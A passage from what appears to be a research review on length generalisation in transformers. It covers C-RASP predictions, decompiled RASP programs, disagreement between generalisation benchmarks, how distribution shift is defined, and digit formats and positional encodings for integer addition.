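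| Parity | Hard | No |
| Sparse all or any | Easy | Yes |
| Sparse parity | Easy | Yes |
| Binary addition | Hard | No |
| Dyck-1, depth up to 4 | Easy | **No** |
| Dyck-1, any depth | Easy | Yes |
| Dyck-2, depth up to 4 | Easy | **No** |
| Dyck-2, any depth | Hard | No |
| One-hop induction | Hard | **Yes** |
| Two-hop induction | Hard | No |
| Three-hop induction | Hard | No |
| Link in a graph | Hard | No |
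| Path in a directed graph | Hard | No |
| Path in an undirected graph | Hard | No |

C-RASP's predictions were right on 13 of the 16 tasks. Predictions from five other theories, which covered all 16, were right on 8 to 10. Ten of the tasks were hard in practice, so predicting failure every time would also have been right on 10. C-RASP's score is therefore three tasks better than that rule's, on a set that the researchers had chosen partly to distinguish between the theories.

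The miss on one-hop induction occurs because C-RASP treats attention as an even average over earlier tokens, but the task requires attention to pick out a token by its content. Altabaa and colleagues proved that this restriction can require very large programs. For a series of retrieval tasks they constructed, the size of any C-RASP program must grow at least in proportion to 2^m / m, where m sets the difficulty, while a single ordinary attention head needs a width only proportional to m.

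Some of the correct predictions may be right for the wrong reason. C-RASP classes parity as hard because no C-RASP program computes it. In a separate experiment at a single input size, networks trained on 65,536 examples of 8-bit parity were right on only 50% to 59% of their training data. Only 256 different 8-bit strings exist, so a large enough network could have memorised them all, and the obstacle was probably training rather than what a transformer can represent. The prediction that models will fail to find a link in a graph also counts as correct, although extra labels and a different input order made the task solvable.

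In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran a much larger test on one class of problems, the regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They devised an algorithm that decides whether a given regular language has a C-RASP program, then trained NoPE transformers on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of up to 500 symbols, the networks stayed almost perfect for languages with a C-RASP program and quickly failed for the others. Networks generalised very differently even on tasks that differed only slightly, such as strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" and strings built from "ab" and "aabb".

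These results come from the best seed for each language, after a search over model settings and up to 1,000 random seeds. They are strong evidence of what a transformer can learn in favourable conditions, but they do not show how often an ordinary training run would succeed.

### Why a prediction of success has no fixed length

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length for training examples from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. For any equation whose solutions must be whole numbers, they can write a C-RASP program that accepts at least one string if the equation has a solution and accepts none if it does not. If a sufficient training length could be calculated, checking every string up to that length would show whether the equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known for decades that no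 algorithm can determine this for all such equations.

The theory guarantees success after training on long enough strings, and 32 pairs of brackets may not have been enough, so the two failures on brackets of limited depth do not refute it. That condition also makes the theory hard to test, because a supporter can attribute any failure to training strings that were too short.

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive framework its authors know of, but describes a paradox that follows from the missing bound. Parity has no C-RASP program, but each of an infinite series of restricted parity problems does, so the theory predicts success on all of them. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) concludes that C-RASP covers too many tasks to yield useful bounds, and instead studies transformers that calculate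 with a fixed number of digits. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues found a sufficient training length for these transformers, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

### Programs found inside trained networks

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether networks that generalise use programs like the ones theorists write down. They translated small trained transformers into a RASP-like language, then removed every part they could without changing the answers. They counted a translation as successful if the shortened program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs.

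Translating the networks into programs worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which networks had generalised from lengths of up to 50 to lengths of up to 150, and for none of the three on which they had not. Among formal languages, it worked for 9 of the 14 on which networks had generalised and for none of the other 3. For finding the most frequent character in a string, the program had 56 lines for a one-layer network and more than 16 million for a four-layer network before simplification, which reduced both to three lines.

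The program for sorting gives most weight to the smallest number larger than the one just written. For brackets nested up to four deep, the program measures the shares of opening and closing brackets and allows the string to end only when they are equal. The C-RASP program uses the same counting method, which the researchers recovered from a network that had learned it from examples.

None of the 135 networks in Altabaa and colleagues' experiment solved this task up to size 256, or 512 brackets. Huang and colleagues tested strings of up to 150 symbols and used learned absolute positional encodings, which were not among the nine encodings that Altabaa and colleagues tried. Either difference could explain why the task looks easy in one paper and hard in the other.

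The failed translations are harder to interpret than the successful ones. The method requires replacing layer normalisation with a simpler operation, which works better in networks that generalise. A translation could therefore fail because of the method, even if a simple program exists. This must have happened for at least some of the five languages on which the networks generalised. However, networks that did not generalise were usually hard to simplify even when the researchers left layer normalisation in place.

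### Measuring whether tests agree

The experiments on positional encodings show that the best method can change with the task, but not how often two tests disagree. Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023), in *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, measured this for compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words and phrases. In one of their four datasets, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "turn left after jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the other three, it translates English into database queries or logical formulas.

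They split the datasets into training and test data in 18 ways. Some splits put the longest examples in the test set, for instance, and others put new sentence patterns there. They tested six approaches on every split: two pretrained models (BART and T5), two LSTMs, a transformer trained from scratch, and a system designed for this kind of problem.

To compare two splits, the researchers calculated their concurrence, the correlation between the scores that the six approaches received on each. They used a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of approaches and asks whether both splits put them in the same order. If there are no ties,

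τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A concurrence of 1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite rankings. The average between different splits was 0.22, meaning about 61% of pairs of methods were ranked in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. For the same split with different seeds, the average was 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. Random variation between training runs therefore explains only part of the disagreement. Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits passed the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high concurrence.

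Splits that tested the same ability did not agree much better. Concurrence between the tests of longer examples on the four datasets ranged from −0.09 to 0.54, with an average of 0.16. The accuracy of three of the approaches shows how the rankings changed.

| Approach | SCAN, longer examples | GeoQuery, longer examples | Spider, longer examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 14.1% | 41.1% | 35.4% |
| One-directional LSTM | 15.3% | 18.5% | 12.7% |
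| Transformer trained from scratch | 0.0% | 22.0% | 17.5% |

A researcher who used only SCAN would conclude that an LSTM handles longer examples better than a transformer does. GeoQuery and Spider, two collections of questions about databases, give the opposite result.

Splits of human-written datasets agreed better with each other (0.54) than splits of computer-generated datasets did (0.22). This is a concern for research on algorithmic tasks, where nearly all the data is computer-generated, although Sun and colleagues had only two such datasets. Word choice also mattered. When they replaced some words in a split with invented ones, the new version's concurrence with the original was between 0.23 and 0.69.

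These were language tasks, not algorithmic ones, and the models are now old. With only six approaches to rank, reversing the order of one pair changes τ by 0.13. The exact figures may therefore not apply to sorting or addition with current models.

Studies of newer models have produced mixed results on related questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) changed the mix of subjects in a test and found significant shifts in language models' ranks in about half of its comparisons. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change over time, ranks models in much the same order as broad external indices. Such agreement is more likely when some models are much stronger than others overall, and it is weak evidence about whether two tests of length generalisation would favour the same positional encoding.

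## How the shift between training and test data is defined

Two research groups that choose the same task may still make the test problems larger in different ways. "Out-of-distribution" means only that the test inputs differ from the training inputs. They may differ in the number of items, the length of the written text, the number of solution steps, the depth of nesting, the range of values or the structure of the input.

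### How one problem can grow in several ways

Suppose a model learns to evaluate sums such as ((2+3)+(4+1)). A researcher can change these problems by one measure and leave the others alone.

| Problem | Numbers | Characters | Additions | Levels of nesting | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ((2+3)+(4+1)), as in training | 4 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (((2+3)+4)+1) | 4 | 13 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| ((7+8)+(9+6)) | 4 | 13 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
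| ((002+003)+(004+001)) | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| (((2+3)+(4+1))+((2+3)+(4+1))) | 8 | 29 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

Rearranging the brackets, using larger numbers and adding leading zeros each change only one measure. Doubling the number of items changes every measure except the largest number, so if the model fails, the researcher cannot tell which change caused the failure.

Graphs can also differ in structure while their size stays the same. A chain of ten nodes and a star of ten nodes both have nine links, so listing the links takes about the same amount of text. But the ends of the chain are nine links apart, while no two nodes in the star are more than two links apart, so finding a path can take many more steps in the chain. Researchers can also change the number of links per node.

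Sometimes a researcher cannot change one measure without changing another. In the sorting experiments of Gatmiry and colleagues, longer lists also had smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers. Keeping the average gap the same in lists of 64 as in lists of 16 would have required raising the largest possible number from 128 to about 492, which would have introduced numbers that never appeared in training. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, had a similar problem with mazes, because a larger grid would have introduced new node names. They kept the grid at 8 × 8 and varied the size of the maze within it from 16 to 64 nodes.

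Shorter problems can be out-of-distribution too. In *Indexing* (2026), each model was trained on inputs of a single length to report the bit at a named position. All 45 models trained on length 32 succeeded at that length, but they averaged 53% and 51% in two tests at other lengths, one of them half as long, where guessing gives 50%. Test problems can also need fewer steps than the training problems. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) describes a model trained to apply a transformation twice. Given a problem that needed the transformation only once, the model padded its working to the two-step length and gave a wrong answer.

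### Splitting the same problems by length and by depth

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) separates length from depth using Boolean expressions built from AND, OR and NOT. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of levels in the tree of dependencies between operations. For example, (1 OR 1) OR ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)) has a length of 5 and a depth of 3.

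One study trained a small GPT-2 model, an early transformer design, on expressions with at most five operators. When test expressions were longer than those in training but equal in length to each other, accuracy fell quickly with depth to about 50%, the level of guessing, and the average correlation between depth and accuracy was −0.92. Among expressions of the same depth, accuracy dropped just beyond the training length and then fluctuated, with an average correlation between length and accuracy of −0.21. Accuracy declined almost identically in models with four and eight layers.

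These correlations probably exaggerate the contrast. Once accuracy is near 50%, extra length cannot lower it much further, which weakens any correlation with length. Depth was still clearly the larger obstacle in this experiment. In *Nested Depth Generalization in Transformers*, general-purpose language models also did poorly on deeply nested logic, even after further training on the task. But the models in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* handled nesting far deeper than in their training data, so a suitable design can overcome the problem.

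*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* applies both splits to a single dataset generator, which produces expressions from small functions, with whole-number results reduced to a single digit. Some functions call themselves. For instance, accum_sum(2, 0) calls itself twice and accum_sum(9, 0) nine times, so two expressions of the same written length can produce traces of very different lengths.

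For the length split, the researchers trained models on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones. For the depth split, they trained on up to 10 levels of nested function calls and tested on more. They measured both length and depth after running the expression. The written expressions had at most three levels of nesting in both training and test data, so measuring depth from the written text would have shown no shift beyond the training range.

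The study compares two learners with the same six-layer transformer design. The full-trace learner reads everything written so far. The recursive learner opens a separate context for each function call and passes only the answer back. The table shows their accuracy on the length split.

| Trace length, as a multiple of 595 tokens | Full-trace learner | Recursive learner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
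| 1 to 1.25 | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 2 to 2.5 | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.7% | 76.4% |

On the depth split, the full-trace learner's accuracy fell steadily as calls went deeper, while the recursive learner's stayed high even at more than twice the training depth. A paper would therefore report a sudden collapse for the full-trace learner if it used only the length split, but a gradual decline if it used only the depth split.

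The same test is also a smaller shift for the recursive learner, because it never reads the whole trace. In the length split, its longest training context was 115 tokens. When the researchers kept only test problems whose contexts were no longer than that, its accuracy on traces more than five times the threshold length rose from 76.4% to 85.0%. In the depth split, every test context was within the training range.

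The researchers attribute the full-trace learner's failure to shortcuts, which are simple patterns in the trace that predict the answer only in the training data. In six further experiments, they planted such a pattern in the training data and broke it at test time. The full-trace learner's accuracy fell to between 0.3% and 14.7%, and it followed the planted pattern on about 70% to 99% of problems. This is strong evidence that it can learn shortcuts, but its failure on the length split may have another cause. Both learners used learned absolute positional encodings, which fail at positions that training did not cover. The full-trace learner needed such positions whenever a trace ran well past the training length, whereas the recursive learner exceeded its own training range only on some of the longest traces. Repeating the length split with a different encoding would show how much the encoding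 contributed to the failure.

### Why an extension ratio is not enough

An extension ratio of 2 may mean going from 10 items to 20 or from 100 to 200. With the average spread of attention scores in Gemma 2B, going from 10 to 20 items barely changes the largest possible weight on one item, but going from 100 to 200 lowers it from 0.75 to 0.60. The dilution of attention is therefore a more serious obstacle in the second case, even though the ratio is the same.

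The length of the training examples matters too. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, built on earlier work showing that transformers generalise to longer inputs once the training length passes some threshold. They derived the first estimates of how large that threshold must be. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* adds the number of examples to the calculation. For strings made of two symbols, its bound can be written in terms of coin tosses:

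examples needed ∝ 1 / P(at least C heads in K fair tosses)

K is the maximum training length and C is the threshold. If C is 10, the probability is 1/1,024 when K is 10, about 0.59 when K is 20, and almost 1 when K is 40. Doubling the maximum length from 10 to 20 therefore cuts the required number of examples by a factor of about 600, but doubling it from 20 to 40 cuts the number by a factor of only 1.7. The bound applies to an idealised learner, and real training may need fewer examples, but it shows that doubling the maximum length can matter much more near the threshold.

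On some tasks, a ratio may still be a sensible unit. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, calculated what share of a one-layer transformer's possible settings, within fixed limits, would solve a task perfectly at length n. When the task is to report the bit at a named position, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/n³, so doubling the length reduces it to about an eighth, whether the starting length is 100 or 1,000. Consistent with this, experiments with maximum training lengths from 11 to 51 gave similar results.

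But even with a fixed ratio and the same training lengths, the results depended heavily on the task. After training on lengths up to 51, the models' average accuracy at ten times that length was 100% for reporting the first bit, 83% for deciding which bit was more common, and 60% for reporting the bit at a named position, where guessing gives 50%. A change to how the model handled positions raised the last figure to 85%.

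The studies also differ in which sizes they include below the maximum.

| Study | What counts as size | Training sizes | Larger test sizes | Largest test size ÷ largest training size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altabaa and colleagues | input size, defined per task | 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 | every multiple of 16 from 48 to 256 | 8 |
| Han and colleagues | tokens | every length from 10 to 20 | 30, 40, 50, 60 and 80 | 4 |
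| *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* | digits or input length | below 20 | 20 to 60, in steps of 5 | about 3 |
| Zhu and Chiang | bits | every length from 1 to 51 (odd lengths only for one task) | up to 511 | about 10 |
| He | operators | up to 5 | 6 to 14 | 2.8 |

The last column gives the highest extension ratio each test could measure, not the ratio the models achieved. Ratios reported for addition also depend on how the digits are written.

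Training on every size and training on a few sizes pose different problems. Training on every length from 10 to 20 includes ten increases of one item, whereas a model trained only on 8, 16, 20, 24 and 32 has to generalise across gaps of four or eight items. This may be difficult if it learns a separate method for each length, as the transformers of Ebrahimi and colleagues seemed to do. The wider spacing might also help by discouraging a rule tied to particular lengths. Altabaa and colleagues did not test sizes between the training ones, so they would not have detected a network that passed at 48 but failed at 28.

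### When a related task provides the longer examples

The maximum training size is ambiguous when a model learns several tasks at once. In their main example, Cai and colleagues trained transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse order. They also trained the same models on two related tasks, adding each pair of digits without carrying and marking where carries occur, with numbers of up to 32 digits.

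Models trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. When models were also trained on the related tasks, the best of them could add numbers of up to about 32 digits, although the training data contained no addition problems that long. Accuracy was low beyond 32 digits. Training on the related tasks therefore increased the length of numbers the models could add, but not beyond the length of the longest training examples.

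The longer tasks had made the later positions familiar, which alone might explain the improvement. To check, the researchers replaced the related tasks with one that used the same format but only required copying the first number. Addition did not improve, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. The model apparently had to practise part of the procedure at the longer length. When a model learned addition and subtraction together, its attention patterns for the two tasks were also more similar at checkpoints where its accuracies on longer inputs were closer.

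The effect was unreliable. The researchers trained five models for each combination of tasks, changing only the initial weights, and some of the models did not benefit. Accuracy at lengths between 17 and 32 digits also rose and fell during training. They report that the effect is strongest when the maximum length of the related tasks is between half and twice that of the main task. However, they measure the effect by the difference in accuracy between the main and related tasks, which is also small when the model fails at both.

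A model might be trained on addition problems of up to 16 digits and on another task with examples of up to length 32, then tested on 32-digit addition. Its extension ratio, the longest test length divided by the longest training length, is 2 if the researcher counts only the addition problems and 1 if the researcher counts every task. Lengths from 17 to 32 are out-of-distribution for addition, but the model has seen them in the other task. If a second study trained the same transformer on addition alone, that model would never have seen those lengths, so comparing the two studies by the longest addition problem each model solves would mix the effect of the model with the effect of the extra data.

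The extra tasks can also change which design looks best. Models with rotary encoding benefited more from the related tasks than models with no positional encoding (NoPE), but Kazemnejad and colleagues had found that NoPE worked better when each model learned a single task.

### Reporting the shift in a standard form

One remedy is to ask researchers to describe each shift in the same terms. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalisation in language processing, using five properties. They also designed an evaluation card, a small grid on which researchers mark where each of their experiments belongs, and a website that produces the card. Their taxonomy became the basis of the GenBench project. The last column of the table shows how one might classify an experiment in which a small transformer is trained on short lists and tested on longer ones.

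| Property | Options | Sorting longer lists |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | practical use, comparison with human cognition, whether the model learned the intended task, fairness | whether the model learned the intended task |
| Type of generalisation | compositional, structural, or across tasks, languages or domains, or robustness | open to interpretation |
| Type of shift | inputs change (covariate), outputs for given inputs change (label), both change (full), or assumed | covariate |
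| Source of the data | natural, natural but deliberately divided, partly generated, fully generated | fully generated |
| Where the shift occurs | between training and test, between fine-tuning and test, between pretraining and later training, between pretraining and test | between training and test |

The card would help a reader notice that one study tests a newly trained model and another a pretrained one. For algorithmic tasks, however, it omits most of the important details, including the training sizes, the test sizes and the unit of size. The 595-token split and the ten-level split would probably get identical cards, because both involve covariate shift between training and test in fully generated data. Adding the sizes and their unit would make studies easier to interpret, but it would not provide a direct comparison between methods tested on different data.

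GenBench later tried to provide shared tests as well. For its first workshop, held in Singapore in December 2023, it invited researchers to contribute tests for a common leaderboard. For the second, GenBench (2024) asked for new versions of existing language-model tests that differ more from a given training corpus. The ACL Anthology, an online archive of research on language processing, lists 19 papers for the 2023 workshop and 14 for the 2024 one under *The workshop on generalisation (benchmarking) in NLP (GenBench)*, and no later editions.

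No one appears to have counted how many papers include a GenBench card, so the evidence on its uptake is indirect. In 2025, Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues surveyed work on evaluation and documentation, judged existing efforts at standardisation insufficient, and proposed a different card. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) has almost the same name as the GenBench cards but describes a separate system, which sorts benchmarks into 18 subject categories, including logical reasoning, mathematics and robustness. None of the categories records how the test data differ from the training data.

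## How the problem is written as text: the case of integer addition

A language model receives a sum as a string of tokens, which researchers can write in several ways without changing the answer. Most research on this choice uses integer addition. A small transformer trained on numbers of up to 40 digits could also add 100-digit numbers in one format, but the same design could not reliably add 40-digit numbers in another.

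### Ways to write one sum

| Form | How 42 + 39 = 81 appears |
|---|---|
| Standard order | 42 + 39 = 81 |
| Reversed order | 24 + 93 = 18 |
| Index hints | a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 |
| Reversed order with index hints | a2b4 + a9b3 = a1b8 |
| Random spacing | 4 2 + 39 = 8 1 |
| Zero-padding | 042 + 039 = 081 |

Some studies reverse only the answer and write 42 + 39 = 18.

In standard order, the model has to write the hardest digit first. The sum 381 + 619 = 1000 begins with a 1 only because the last column, 1 + 9, produces a carry that passes through the other two. If the second number were 618, the answer would be 999. The model therefore has to take every column into account before it writes its first token.

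In reversed order, the model can work from the units upwards, as children learn to do at school. If column i contains the digits a and b, and c is the carry coming in, then

answer digit = (a + b + c) mod 10

and the column passes on a carry if a + b + c is at least 10. The carry does not appear in the text, but the model can work it out from the previous column, which produced a carry exactly when its answer digit is smaller than a + b. If a column contains 5 and 4 and its answer digit is 0, for instance, it must have produced a carry. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, found that one attention head in a small trained transformer seemed to attend to these three digits. There are only 200 combinations of two digits and a carry, so short sums can teach the model all of them.

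Reversing the digits does not help the model find which digits to add. When both numbers have n digits, which zero-padding guarantees, the next two digits to add are n and 2n + 1 tokens back. These distances are 40 and 81 for 40-digit numbers, and 100 and 201 for 100-digit numbers. Training on short sums therefore does not cover the distances that long sums need. *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) describes a model with absolute positional encoding whose accuracy dropped drastically between five digits and six.

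Index hints solve this by giving digits with the same place value the same label. Once the model has written "b" in its answer, it can find the earlier b's and read the digit after each one, much as in the one-hop induction task. The hints double the length of the text, which can quadruple the time and memory needed for training. The model also has to write the hints itself, in the right order.

Random spacing is meant to stop the model from relying on exact positions. *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023) put a space between neighbouring characters with probability 0.3 and trained on numbers of 2 to 10 digits. The models could add 11-digit numbers but had trouble with longer ones.

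### Random sums rarely test long carries

The benefit of reversed order depends on which sums are in the test. A carry continues through a column only if its two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in one random column out of ten. A carry entering a run of five columns therefore passes through all of them only once in 100,000 cases.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues introduced index hints in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* and tested random sums separately from sums with the longest possible carries. Their models failed at addition just beyond the training lengths without hints, but with hints they could add longer random numbers in either standard or reversed digit order. On 50-digit sums with the longest carries, models using standard order failed completely, while most of those using reversed order answered every sum correctly once the training data included numbers of more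 than 40 digits.

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues then changed the training data so that carries of every length were equally common. Models trained on this data could also solve longer sums with long carries in standard order, so the weakness of standard order came partly from a lack of suitable examples. Researchers using only random sums would have missed both the weakness and the remedy.

### From 40 digits to 100

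In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) combined these formats with different positional encodings. Their main model had 25 million parameters and six layers. They trained it on 30 million sums with numbers of 1 to 40 digits, and tested it on 1,000 sums at each length. In the best of 10 trials, it scored more than 98% on 100-digit sums (an extension ratio of 2.5).

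The successful recipe used reversed order, index hints and FIRE, a relative positional encoding. FIRE adds a number to the attention score between a token at position i and an earlier token at position j:

bias = f(log(c(i − j) + 1) / log(c · max(L, i) + 1))

Here f is a small neural network, and c and L are numbers the model learns. The fraction lies between 0 and 1 however long the input is. The researchers also randomised the position numbers during training, as Ruoss and colleagues had done. They drew the hints from an ordered list of 102 symbols, starting at a random place, so training on short sums still used the whole list. The list is just long enough for 100-digit numbers, whose sum can have 101 digits.

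With the same format, the other three encodings (rotary, NoPE and KerpleLog) performed noticeably worse beyond 60 digits, even in their best trials. KerpleLog subtracts a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the distance between tokens. Changing the format affected the encodings differently.

| Change to the recipe | FIRE | NoPE | Rotary | KerpleLog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No index hints | Poor even at 40 digits | Poor even at 40 digits | Moderate up to 40 digits, poor beyond | Moderate up to 40 digits, poor beyond |
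| Standard order | Worse, declining beyond 60 digits | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| Random spacing added | Much worse | Much worse | Slightly better | Slightly better |

Randomised positions greatly improved FIRE but made KerpleLog much worse. Random spacing helped with rotary encoding but hurt with FIRE, so researchers who each tested it with only one of these two encodings would disagree about whether to recommend it.

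Without hints, models trained on 10-digit numbers often failed at 11 digits because they added digits next to the correct ones. Placing matching digits side by side in the problem only moved the mistakes to neighbouring digits of the answer, which is good evidence that finding the right digits was the main difficulty. Errors were about equally common with and without a carry, but this is weaker evidence that carries are easy, because the test sums were random and seldom had long chains of carries.

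Larger models were not consistently better. A model with 5 million parameters reached 80% accuracy on 100-digit sums and did better than one with 268 million. Training on longer numbers helped much more than increasing model size.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers the model could add | Extension ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits | 1.0 |
| 20 digits | 25 digits | 1.25 |
| 30 digits | 45 digits | 1.5 |
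| 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |

The models trained on shorter numbers had more examples, up to 120 million for the 10-digit model, so a lack of examples does not explain their lower ratios.

### The same recipe with different seeds

The result at 100 digits was not reliable. The researchers trained 10 FIRE models on the same data in the same order, changing only the initial weights. All 10 had almost no training error and were perfect at the training lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely. At 100 digits, two models had accuracy close to zero. In the other eight, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

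The order of the training data mattered too. The researchers trained 15 models, one for each combination of three sets of initial weights and five data orders. Results differed considerably between data orders even with the same initial weights, although some initial weights worked well with every order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, so stopping at a different step could change the result. Adjusting weight decay, a standard way to keep a network's weights small, made success only slightly more likely.

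### A comparison of five papers

Zhou, Alon and colleagues compare their extension ratio with those of four earlier studies in a figure.

| Study | Ratio in the figure | Where the result came from |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues (2023) | 1.0 | Copied from the original paper |
| *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* | 1.1 | Copied from the original paper |
| Kazemnejad and colleagues | 1.125 | Copied from the original paper |
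| Zhou, Bradley and colleagues | 1.5 | Best of 10 trials |
| Zhou, Alon and colleagues | 2.5 | Best of 10 trials |

The figure shows that one trained transformer could add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in its training data, a higher ratio than the other four studies achieved. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new recipe, because the studies also differed in their training lengths, models, amounts of data and number of trials.

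Training length alone can reverse the ranking of the two methods. The random-spacing study trained on numbers of up to 10 digits and reached 11, a ratio of 1.1. The new recipe from Zhou, Alon and colleagues has a ratio of 2.5 in the figure, but its ratio was 1.0 when they trained their model on numbers of up to 10 digits, so 2.5 and 1.1 are not a fair comparison of the two methods. The results at 10 digits do not show that random spacing is better either, because the two studies differed in other ways too.

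The ratio of 1.125 probably compares a model that showed its working with models that answered directly. It matches an increase from 8 digits to 9, but Kazemnejad and colleagues used a limit of 8 only when the model wrote out its working, and normally trained on problems of up to size 20. Zhou, Alon and colleagues also list all the earlier studies as using reversed order, but the example in Kazemnejad and colleagues' paper is in standard order: "5 3 7 2 6 + 1 9 1 7", with the answer "5 5 6 4 3".

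### Is it better to have no positional encoding?

Zhou, Alon and colleagues present their result as contradicting Kazemnejad and colleagues, who found that NoPE generalised better than the more elaborate encodings, but the two studies' experiments differed in almost every respect.

| | Kazemnejad and colleagues | Zhou, Alon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten, including addition | Addition |
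| Form of the sum | Standard order, spaces between digits, inside a sentence | Reversed order with index hints |
| Encodings | NoPE, T5, ALiBi, rotary, sine-and-cosine | NoPE, FIRE, rotary, KerpleLog |
| Usual maximum training size | 20 | 40 |
| Examples | 100,000 per task, 15% of them for validation | 30 million |
| Parameters | About 107 million | 25 million |
| Trials | 3 | Best of 10 in the main comparison |

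The simplest explanation is that Kazemnejad and colleagues did not test FIRE. NoPE can be better than the four encodings they tried and still be worse than FIRE, so the results need not conflict.

The format also matters but does not fully explain the disagreement. Without index hints, FIRE lost its lead and did worse than rotary encoding at 40 digits, so its advantage depends on how the sum is written. But NoPE did equally badly at that length, so removing the hints does not reproduce Kazemnejad and colleagues' ranking either.

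Training length partly explains NoPE's poor result without hints. NoPE and FIRE did reasonably well within the training range when it was 1 to 10 digits, and failed only when it was 1 to 40. Kazemnejad and colleagues' limit of 20 lies between the two. However, no encoding generalised much beyond the training lengths when trained on 1 to 10 digits, so a shorter range does not by itself make NoPE the best choice for longer sums.

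The choice of tasks probably contributes too. Kazemnejad and colleagues ranked the encodings on each task and averaged the ranks, so an encoding could come first overall without being best at addition. But when their models wrote out the working for each column, NoPE and T5's encoding were the best at addition. This helped with addition regardless of the encoding, but not with the other mathematical tasks. The best layout for the working differed between encodings.

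I think the missing encoding and the index hints explain most of the disagreement. Researchers could settle it by training models with FIRE on Kazemnejad and colleagues' ten tasks, and models with each of the encodings on addition, with and without hints, at both maximum lengths.

The ranking may matter less for pretrained models. Kazemnejad and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on computer code, using NoPE, ALiBi or rotary encoding, and then trained them further on the same tasks. In preliminary tests, the three performed identically. The researchers attribute this to pretraining on texts of 1,024 tokens, far longer than the problems.

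### Giving matching digits the same position

Later methods moved the information in index hints from the text to the positional encoding. Cho and colleagues gave digits in the same column the same position number. In 653 + 049, the two hundreds digits might both get 6, the tens digits 7 and the units digits 8, and the digits of the answer get matching numbers. This does not lengthen the text, and the model does not have to write hints.

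They trained one-layer models on numbers of 1 to 30 digits, with zero-padding and a reversed answer. The median accuracy of eight runs stayed above 95% up to 200 digits, 6.7 times the longest training length. For each run, however, they tested the version of the model that did best on a separate set of 200-digit sums. The model did not train on those sums, but using them to choose the version probably makes the result somewhat too favourable.

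The best format still depended on the model. One-layer models were nearly perfect with zero-padding and a reversed answer. Six-layer models did slightly worse with that format, but did better than one-layer models when either the padding or the reversal was missing.

Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with shared position numbers can add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. With 37 entries per vector, their formula allows numbers of 1,022 digits. A one-layer NoPE model must begin its answers to 12 + 30 and 21 + 30 with the same digit, because the two problems contain the same tokens in a different order. It can get at most 6.2% of three-digit sums right. This limit does not apply to deeper models, such as those in the other two studies.

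McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, developed a similar method called Abacus embeddings. They label each digit with its position in its number, counting from the units, and write all numbers in reverse without padding. They also used looped transformers, which reuse the same layers. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, five models with both features each scored at least 95% on 120-digit sums, six times the maximum training length. In the main experiments, averaged over three runs, a looped design raised accuracy on sums beyond the training range from 92.9% to 99.1%.

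### How the settings limit the ratio

With Abacus embeddings, the researchers decide in advance how far the model can possibly generalise. During training, the first digit gets a random position number between 1 and k, so that short numbers also use high positions. If the longest training numbers have n digits, the highest position in training is k + n − 1, and the largest possible extension ratio is

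(k + n − 1) / n

For n = 20 and k = 101, this gives 120 / 20 = 6, the reported ratio. For n = 30 and k = 175, it gives 204 / 30 = 6.8, the highest ratio in the paper. The models still had to learn to use those positions correctly, and they had difficulty with the highest ones because these rarely occurred in training. But the difference between 6 and 6.8 reflects the choice of k more than how well the models learned to add.

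Cho and colleagues' method has a similar limit, which they set at 200 digits. Models trained on up to 30 and up to 40 digits both reached it, giving ratios of 6.7 and 5. The second ratio is lower only because neither model could go beyond 200 digits.

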